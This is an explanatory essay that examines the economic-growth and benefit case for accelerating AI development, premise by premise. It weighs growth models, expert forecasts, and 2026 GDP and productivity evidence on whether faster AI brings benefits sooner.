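# The Case for Faster AI Development on Grounds of Growth and Benefit, and How It Is Assessed

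## The argument for faster AI development, premise by premise

In debates over AI policy, acceleration means making AI capabilities arrive earlier than they would by default, through more investment, fewer restrictions or public support. One common argument for it is that AI will make people richer and healthier, so each year of delay means less wealth and more deaths. Critics reply that moving faster raises the risk of accidents and misuse, and some include human extinction among the risks.

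People often combine the growth argument with a different one, that a rival such as China will develop advanced AI first. The two need separate treatment because a country could have reason to move faster on either one even if the other were wrong.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from growth and benefit needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring large economic growth and other large benefits, such as cures for diseases.
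2. Faster development will bring those benefits sooner.
3. The benefits will reach people widely.
4. The benefits outweigh the added risk.
5. Slowing down would not buy enough safety to be worth its cost.

In this argument, "advanced AI" can mean somewhat better versions of current software, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the range of cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Both the expected benefits and the feared risks grow with the system's capability. An advocate who cites the benefits of superintelligence but the risks of an office assistant is using the term in two different senses.

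Premise 2 can fail, though it looks like a truism. Suppose a model that can design a new cancer drug arrives a year early. Patients get the drug a year early only if the laboratories, clinical trials and factories are also ready a year early. If they aren't, some of that year is lost.

Premises 4 and 5 are also easy to confuse. A driver in thick fog may be right that getting home is worth the risk of a crash, yet still do better by waiting an hour for the fog to lift. Many defences of AI compare having it with never having it. That comparison can establish premise 4 but not premise 5, because almost nobody who wants to slow AI down proposes to do without it forever.

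The argument can still hold if one of its premises is weaker than claimed. If the gains reach only half as many people as an advocate hoped, the benefits in premise 4 shrink, but they may still outweigh the risk.

### What "faster" can mean

People who call for faster AI may mean the overall pace or a small change to it. Someone can believe that a fifty-year delay would be a disaster and that six more months of testing before a particular release would do little harm, so an argument against the long delay does not settle whether the short one is justified. Some self-described accelerationists even want a slower pace now. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

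Development, which is building more capable AI, differs from diffusion, which is the spread of AI into use by firms, hospitals, schools and governments. A hospital that starts using an existing model to read scans benefits without any new frontier research. In principle, a country could stop training larger models and still gain for years from the ones it had. It could also spend heavily on training while its hospitals and schools barely changed.

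Proposals also differ in how they would speed up AI development. Removing a restriction lets companies do what they already want to do, while a subsidy pays them to do more than they would choose. The leaders of a prosperity research programme at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argue mainly for lighter regulation, though they also want clear guidelines, tests of AI systems for fairness and reliability, and government retraining for workers. Their growth figures are weak support for premise 1. They put AI's contribution to the US economy at $4.4 trillion by 2030 without showing how that number was calculated, and they take a global figure of $13 trillion from the consultancy McKinsey. They respond to worries about job losses, biased algorithms and monopoly but do not weigh catastrophic risk, so their version of premise 4 covers only the milder harms.

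Someone can favour faster diffusion of AI and still accept limits on its development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds this position, so neither "for" nor "against" acceleration describes his view well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he proposed that the US government should have the power to block the release of frontier models that fail safety tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. In the same essay he asked drug regulators to move faster. He wrote that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that a surge of AI-designed candidates would overwhelm it. He wants agencies to set standards now, for example for accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests.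 He treats the two cases differently because, he argues, AI itself presents new dangers that emerge quickly, whereas medicine already has a cautious system built for a slower age.

### Growth, discounting and expected value

Economists measure most of the promised gains through productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of input. AI could raise labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that does not come from adding workers or machines.

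Small differences in growth rates matter because growth compounds, with each year's increase building on the last. An economy that grows at rate *g* for *t* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size.

| Growth per year | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.64 |
| 2.5% | 1.85 |
| 4% | 2.67 |

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth leaves the economy 13% larger after 25 years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei says he has been told that an extra half point or point of annual productivity growth would transform the projections for Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes for older people.

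Acceleration usually offers much less than the difference between 1.64 and 2.67 in the table, which compares an economy that never gets the faster growth with one that has it for all 25 years. Suppose AI will raise growth from 2% to 4% whenever it arrives, and a policy brings its arrival forward by one year. The economy then grows at 4% instead of 2% for that year, and afterwards stays about 2% larger than it would have been. That is a great deal of money every year, but far less than the roughly 60% difference between the top and bottom rows.

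Economists compare gains that arrive at different times by discounting, which means counting a later benefit for less than an equal one now. At a discount rate of 3%, $100 due in 25 years is worth about $48 today; at 1% it is worth about $78. Economists discount partly because people are impatient and partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. Many philosophers accept the second reason when the benefit is money, but reject impatience as a reason when the benefit is someone's life.

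The argument accounts for risk using expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success with AI is worth *V* and that building it now carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the gains. The expected value of building now is 0.9*V*. At a 3% discount rate, waiting a year reduces the present value of success to *V*/1.03, so waiting has the higher expected value only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe below about 7.3%. At a 1% discount rate, the chance only has to fall below 9.1%. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about a one-year delay because they use different discount rates.

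The example favors speed too much in one respect, because a real catastrophe could also destroy what people already have. If those losses were as large as the hoped-for gains, then even at the 3% rate, reducing the risk from 10% to 8.8% would justify a year's delay. The 10% risk is also not fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers build and test their systems. The value of a year's delay therefore depends on how people use the year.

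### The main statements of the case

The best-known manifesto for speed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), starts from the claim that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He says that slowing AI "will cost lives", and he calls deaths a form of murder if they could have been averted by an AI that was prevented from existing.

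The manifesto supports premise 1 mostly with history, citing the Green Revolution in farming as the answer to starvation, vaccines as the answer to pandemics, and electric light as the answer to darkness. That record is strong, and anyone who expects AI to break with it needs to explain why. For premise 3, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, whose work he summarises as showing that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the other 98%. That figure doesn't show how the 98% is divided between rich and poor, or between a software engineer and the clerk whose job the software does. It also fits poorly with his enthusiasm for free markets, because economists normally treat a low private share of the gains as a reason for governments to subsidise research, which companies will otherwise do too little of.

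Andreessen barely defends premises 4 and 5. His manifesto lists "existential risk", the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as one of many names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology. He gives no estimate of the danger and no reason to think it small. He comes closest to defending premise 5 when he complains that excessive precaution held back civilian nuclear power and caused enormous suffering. If he is right, caution can do great harm, but he would still have to show that caution about AI would add little safety.

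Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a looser, online movement. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, which welcomes the movement as a corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, traces it to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement reached a wide public in 2023. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out its reasoning most fully. It starts from a theory in physics that matter tends to organise itself to capture and use up more energy. It presents life and intelligence as results of this tendency, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to where a civilisation can use them. It argues that accelerationists should help this process along and follow "the will of the universe", and it professes no special loyalty to biological life.

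This argument rests on physics rather than human benefit. Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, and people would still have to decide whether they wanted it. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The argument leaves premises 1 and 3, understood as claims about what people will gain, largely undefended.

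The stronger part of e/acc is its argument against control. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to predict, and that their rules suppress the variety that lets a society adapt. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more. This is a serious argument for letting many firms try many uses of AI, and so for removing restrictions on diffusion. It is weaker for the most dangerous systems. Variety helps a population because the failures die out and the rest survive, which cannot be relied on if one failure could destroy everyone.

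Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the benefits in the most detail. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His main case is biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that talent is what limits progress. Scientists developed CRISPR some 25 years after learning of the bacterial mechanism behind it. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine could fit into 5 to 10. He expects less than a hundredfold speed-up because cells take time to grow and some experiments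 have to be done in sequence. The possible results he lists include ending most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

Amodei is more hesitant about premise 3. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he says he has less confidence in AI's power to fix inequality than in its power to invent things. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would lift sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years. Even at that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a head would rise to only about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per head is around $13,000, so catching up would take the full decade, and longer if the population grew.

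The essay does not argue for acceleration. It describes a world in which "everything goes right", and its 5-to-10-year period begins only once powerful AI exists, so it leaves open whether anyone should try to build powerful AI sooner. Amodei writes that he focuses on the risks partly because human choices can greatly change them, whereas market forces will probably deliver AI and many of its benefits anyway. In a footnote he adds that the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. The essay is not about premises 2, 4 and 5. Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeated his hopes for medicine and growth and called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models.

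## How much AI could raise economic growth

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total economic growth of 30% a year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI will do. Some economists treat it as a tool that makes existing tasks cheaper, while others treat it as a new supply of researchers, or as a general replacement for human labour that an economy can buy more of. The claim that AI will bring large growth looks very strong if AI can replace workers, but weak if it only makes existing tasks cheaper.

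### Cheaper tasks

Task-based accounting treats the economy as a long list of tasks, from drafting contracts to laying bricks, and weights each by its share of total costs. When AI makes some of them cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI takes on tasks that make up 5% of the economy and cuts their cost by 15%, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. Over ten years, that adds about 0.075 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If AI instead affects tasks that make up 40% of the economy and cuts their cost by 30%, productivity rises by 12%, or about 1.1 points a year for a decade.

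The small version of the example gives a result close to the best-known estimate of this kind. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that realistic near-term use of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low figure to his finding that most of the tasks AI could affect were low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both.

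Other economists soon produced larger estimates than Acemoglu's. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do with extra software built around it, and projected a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points. But in 2025 Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would make the US economy only 1.5% larger by 2035. The highest of these estimates is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's, and most of the difference comes from guesses about how many tasks AI can do profitably and how soon firms will use it for them. Because such guesses become outdated quickly, Acemoglu's figure now makes more sense as an estimate of what the AI of 2024 could add than as a forecast for the 2030s.

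Even with generous inputs, task-based accounting yields only a one-time gain, and growth falls back to its old rate once firms have automated the tasks. Because the method counts cost savings on a fixed list of tasks, it also leaves out the value of new products, such as drugs that nobody has invented yet. Aghion and Bunel accept that the gains they estimate will probably fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

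### More researchers

In idea-production models, long-run growth comes from discovery. A simple version is:

growth rate of technology = λ × *R* ÷ *A*^*b*

*R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, λ is a scaling constant, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If *b* is zero, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. If *b* is positive, steady growth requires ever more researchers. In the long run, technology grows at about the growth rate of the research workforce divided by *b*.

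If *b* = 3 and the research workforce grows by 2.4% a year, technology grows by 0.8% a year, close to the recent US rate of just under 1%. If AI systems that can do research on their own then multiplied the effective number of researchers by ten, technology growth would jump to 8%. It would then fall back towards 0.8%, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The lasting effect would be a level of technology about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been.

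Growth stays high only if the AI research workforce keeps expanding. If that workforce grows by 20% a year, technology growth settles at around 6% a year, several times the current rate. No country can increase its number of human scientists that fast for decades, but a company can keep adding AI researchers as long as it can buy the chips and electricity to run them.

Much therefore depends on *b*, which economists are unsure of. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that output per researcher was falling in many fields. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, cites newer work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of that fall to a decline in the average researcher's ability as the profession expanded. If they are right, ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the raw figures suggest. That would favour AI-driven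 research, because AI scientists can be copied without any loss of ability.

### AI in place of workers

The largest forecasts come from models in which AI can do nearly all human work. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises a review of these models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who use "explosive growth" to mean growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the current rate in rich economies. They argue that labour is probably the only key input an economy can't expand by spending money, as it can by building more factories. If AI systems can do what workers do, buying more AI systems would have the same effect as adding workers.

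A feedback loop then starts. If an economy doubles both its machines and its workers, it can double its output with the technology it already has. But the doubled workforce includes twice as many researchers, so technology improves and output more than doubles. The economy invests part of the larger output in still more machines and AI workers, and the next doubling comes sooner. With *b* = 3, as in the earlier example, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises the level of technology by about a quarter. If we ignore the lag between research and results, and the first doubling of inputs takes ten years, the next takes eight years and the one after that 6.4. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years.

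No real economy can do that, so something must eventually break the loop, and the dispute is over how soon. Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits are a long way off, since energy use could grow a thousandfold and cities could cover about a hundred times as much land. They also doubt that a shortage of computing power would spread automation over a long enough period to matter. They put the largest plausible gap in computation between AI that first affects the economy and AI that automates all of it at a factor of ten billion, which better hardware and software could close in under forty years.

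They take three objections more seriously: strict regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and difficulty in making AI do what its users intend. If firms couldn't trust AI with a quarter of all tasks, and the other tasks depended heavily on those, explosive growth might never happen. Research on making AI reliable could therefore raise growth, even though people debating acceleration often say that safety work slows growth.

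After weighing about a dozen objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. That figure is their judgement rather than a model's output. The models establish only that, under standard assumptions, growth accelerates once AI can replace labour generally.

### RAND's assistive and autonomous scenarios

Sytsma used a model with both an idea-production equation and AI workers to compare two extreme futures for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems work and do research unaided, and firms can create more of them by buying computing hardware. Because nobody knows the right values for most AI-related quantities in the model, Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

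| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045 the Agent World economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of the Tool World economy, but a minority of runs with runaway growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, the Agent World economy would be about 1.65 times as large. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing hardware can support, a number that varies a thousandfold across the runs. In about 2% of runs, where agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce, the Tool World economy is slightly larger.

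The comparison's assumptions favour autonomous AI. Tools in the model speed up researchers but don't directly help workers such as accountants or nurses, so Tool World leaves out the gains that task-based accounting measures. The model also assumes that agents are safe, substitute perfectly for people and cause no social disruption. Sytsma acknowledges that these assumptions set an upper bound.

Sytsma also uses the model to estimate the cost of delay. Bringing the takeoff of AI agents forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, though the uncertainty is wide. Forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would make sense if it brought safety or other benefits worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. A serious catastrophe could easily cost more than that, so the model does not settle whether to speed up development, even though it was built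 to show the upside of autonomous AI.

Sytsma finds that growth improves only a little when AI agents make up between 10% and 50% of the research workforce, and that the large gains appear once they pass 90%. This result points to the main objection to all forecasts of very fast growth.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

Tasks are complements when each is worth more if the others also get done. A restaurant with ovens that cook instantly still can't serve customers faster than its waiters can carry plates. When most tasks in an economy are complements, the tasks AI can't do limit the value of the tasks it can do.

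A hypothetical team needs 100 hours of work to make one product, spread over many steps that are all required. AI takes over some of the hours, and the people move to the remaining work. The table shows how many products the team can then make in the time that one used to take.

| Share of the work AI takes over | If AI is ten times as fast | If AI is instant and free |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
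| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does half the work, making it infinitely fast instead of ten times as fast raises output only from 1.8 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Output would rise far more if AI could take over some of the remaining steps, even at a modest speed. Making AI faster at things it can already do therefore adds little to growth.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built the most developed version of this argument and fitted it to US history. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they find that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. On their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to rapidly improving machines. They estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth, according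 to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

The model attributes half of past growth to automation, but its forecast is cautious because the remaining human tasks hold back total output until very few are left. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which delays the large gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites two results from the joint paper, that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. An extra 4% by 2040 is about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

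Growth could still be explosive despite weak links. In the table, going from 50% to 99% automation with instant AI multiplies output by fifty. Growth averages 4% a year if that takes a century and 48% if it takes ten years. People who accept the same arithmetic can therefore expect very different growth rates, depending on how quickly they think AI will take over the last human tasks.

Most of the replies to Jones and Tonetti concern this speed. Jones's own fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches 13% growth by 2040. A blogger who heard Jones present the work expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows (Bayesian Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a formal model by Davidson and colleagues in which runaway growth is possible despite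 bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise expect a surge in growth if most automation happens within about ten years, even if some of the work still needs people.

Defenders of the weak-links view can answer that some human tasks will resist automation however good AI becomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies verification, meaning people's checks on what AI has done, as such a task. It argues that the last 1% of essential oversight would prevent runaway growth even after AI had taken over 99% of the execution. The table supports this claim only in part. With 1% of the work left to people, output stops rising at a hundred times its starting level, which can still leave room for decades of extraordinary growth. An economy growing at 2% a year would need more than 230 years to reach that level.

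Weak links also affect whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. Jones points out that they may slow the benefits while speeding up the harm, because growth takes off only after nearly all of an economy's links improve, while an attacker needs to break only one. AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else might add little to growth but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

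### What economists and other forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to put numbers on these possibilities for the US economy. Their survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and covered five groups: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours to complete on average, so the answers reflect more thought than those in a normal poll. The length also kept the response rate low, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had identified as well known, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this changed little.

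Respondents gave forecasts for GDP growth as they actually expected it, and then for three scenarios describing what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
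- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

In the scenarios, AI counted as able to perform a task only if it could do so as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI could do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how widely firms would use it.

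The median forecast across the groups was growth of about 2.5% a year for 2025–2029, and economists also forecast 2.5% for 2045–2049. That is barely above the recent average of 2.4%, though most official and private forecasters expected only about 2%. On average, the economists gave a 39% chance of slow progress, 47% of moderate progress and 14% of rapid progress. They expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year up to 2030, compared with a recent rate of 0.97%. If AI accounts for all of that increase, its contribution is about three times Acemoglu's estimate.

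Accounts of the survey give two growth figures for the rapid scenario, "around 4%" and 3.5%. Both are correct because they come from different groups of respondents.

| Median forecast of annual growth if AI progress is rapid | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Economists and AI experts pooled | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
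| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the combined forecast of economists and AI experts for 2045–2049, which is "around 4%". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, gives the forecast of economists alone for the same years, which is 3.5%. The 2045–2049 forecasts are a better guide than the 2025–2029 ones to what respondents think advanced AI would do, because most of the earlier period passes before the AI in the scenario has to exist.

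No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth, though a quarter of the AI experts forecast 10% or more for the late 2040s if progress is rapid. The economists expected less mainly because they thought adoption would be slow and uneven. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

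Even giving that history due weight, growth of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with the scenario. It would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists otherwise expect. By the rough arithmetic of the weak-links table, AI could produce that gain by taking over a fifth of the work, but in the scenario it would by then have been able to do most work cheaply and reliably for twenty years. The economists must expect adoption to stay very incomplete, or other problems to cancel much of the gain. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside the questions. The economists were also unsure, with a median range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

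The survey found that economists disagree more about how much growth a given AI scenario would bring than about which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues split up the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 to test the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario made up 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%. Almost all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

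That result follows partly from how little difference the economists think AI will make. A sceptical economist in the survey might give rapid progress a 7% chance and a more optimistic one 20%. If rapid progress adds about one point to growth, the gap between those odds changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. The same gap would matter far more to someone who thought rapid progress would add 25 points. The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI's abilities, so one respondent may have pictured AI slightly better than people and another a superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had little effect, because respondents' written explanations described broadly similar systems.

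### What the AI progress of 2026 does to these forecasts

The 14% chance of rapid progress is probably out of date, because AI systems have become much more capable since the survey closed. It may have been out of date even before then. The separate Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the questions between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey. The two panels recruited different people, so the later date may explain only some of the difference.

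Higher odds of rapid progress would not raise the economists' growth forecasts much. Their overall forecast of about 2.5% for 2025–2029 matches the average of their median forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the probability they gave it. If rapid progress became certain, the forecast would rise to 3.3% for that period and 3.5% for the late 2040s. An economist who accepted every capability gain of 2026 but kept the same view of how economies absorb technology would still expect less than one percentage point of extra growth before 2030.

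Later forecasts fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the same panel's answers from June and July 2026. The median expert expected growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, the same figure the panel had given for the United States in February. The experts also saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), forecasters raised their US growth forecast for 2029 from 1.9% to 2.3% but cut those for 2026 and 2027. These changes are weak evidence about AI because forecasters revise such numbers for many reasons.

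The forecasts from before March 2026 are therefore partly out of date. Their odds of AI becoming highly capable need revising upwards, but their estimates of how capable AI affects growth depend on beliefs about adoption and bottlenecks. A new model's test scores can't confirm or refute those beliefs. The evidence has to come from the firms, laboratories and hospitals that use AI.

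## What has been measured so far, and whether faster development brings benefits sooner

"AI-driven growth" can mean growth from building AI or growth from using it. Companies that build AI pay for data centres and chips, and that spending counts towards GDP straight away. Using AI raises growth only if people produce more with the same hours and equipment. The argument for acceleration depends mainly on the gains from use, but most of the growth that economists can trace to AI so far comes from building it.

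### Data centres in the GDP figures

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), up from the bureau's first estimate of 3.4% a month earlier. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to spending on AI infrastructure and software, and to consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment, which includes the computers in data centres, rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, as Wiseman reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

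Much of that equipment came from abroad. GDP is what households, businesses and governments spend, plus exports and minus imports, so it counts only what the country itself produced. If a company spends $10 million on imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $10 million and GDP doesn't change. Spending the same amount on American builders and materials for a data centre raises GDP by $10 million.

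In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted from it. That comparison leaves out spending on building data centres and power stations, more of which stays in the country. AI spending therefore probably raised growth, but by much less than the surge in computer investment suggests.

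Importing AI equipment does not in itself lower GDP, because the equipment is also counted as investment or as stock in warehouses, and subtracting imports only cancels that out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, presents these imports as a drag on growth, citing analysts who calculated that they subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. That figure does not show that AI spending held the economy back. The report also links the surge in imports to a 15% tariff due to start on 4 December, so some of the equipment may have arrived earlier than it otherwise would have.

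The building boom has strained the rest of the economy. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, after previously falling. Investment in buildings other than data centres has been shrinking since the start of 2025, and Baker argues that AI projects are taking construction workers and other resources away from it. If so, some AI spending has replaced other investment rather than adding to the total.

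None of these figures depends on whether AI has made anyone more productive. The data centres would have added just as much to third-quarter GDP even if they never proved useful.

### What the Federal Reserve's economists found

The fullest official review of the evidence on AI's use is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four staff economists at the US central bank (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that the effects on aggregate productivity growth "appear to be small so far". US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it covers little of the time firms have had the strongest current models.

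Not everyone reads the national figures this way. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no sign of AI in them but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. An increase that began before firms widely used AI must have started for another reason, though AI could have added to it later. It may be some time before the national figures can show whether AI is raising productivity, because even the OECD's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

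One reason for the small effect is that few firms use AI heavily. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Around the same time, 69% of businesses in a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported using it, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the gap probably comes from which firms answered and what they counted as use, since the Census data include many very small businesses. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

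Executives at US firms surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported productivity gains from AI and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. If that pattern holds, task-based estimates such as Acemoglu's, which count only cost savings, leave out the main source of firms' gains from AI.

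AI's effect on prices is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because the software now includes AI features. Together these increases raised headline inflation. The effects on employment look small and mixed, with some signs of change for early-career workers.

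The same economists still think AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects", because it has the features of a general-purpose technology like electricity. It spreads widely, leads to further inventions, and keeps improving. Their paper therefore supports the forecast that AI will bring large growth, but they have found little of that growth in the data so far.

### From a task to a finished product

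Software is a good place to look for larger effects because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a 2026 study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. The study compared developers who used AI tools with those who didn't. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

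The researchers blame the human work that comes after the code is written. The weak-links arithmetic roughly shows how much that work matters. If coding activity is a fair measure of speed, AI made developers up to 2.8 times as fast at coding. That would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. With that share, even instant and free coding would raise releases by only 56%.

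The flat downloads are harder to interpret. The extra apps may be worse than the old ones, or they may compete for users who have no more time for apps than before. Download counts also leave out software that companies write for their own use and improvements to existing apps.

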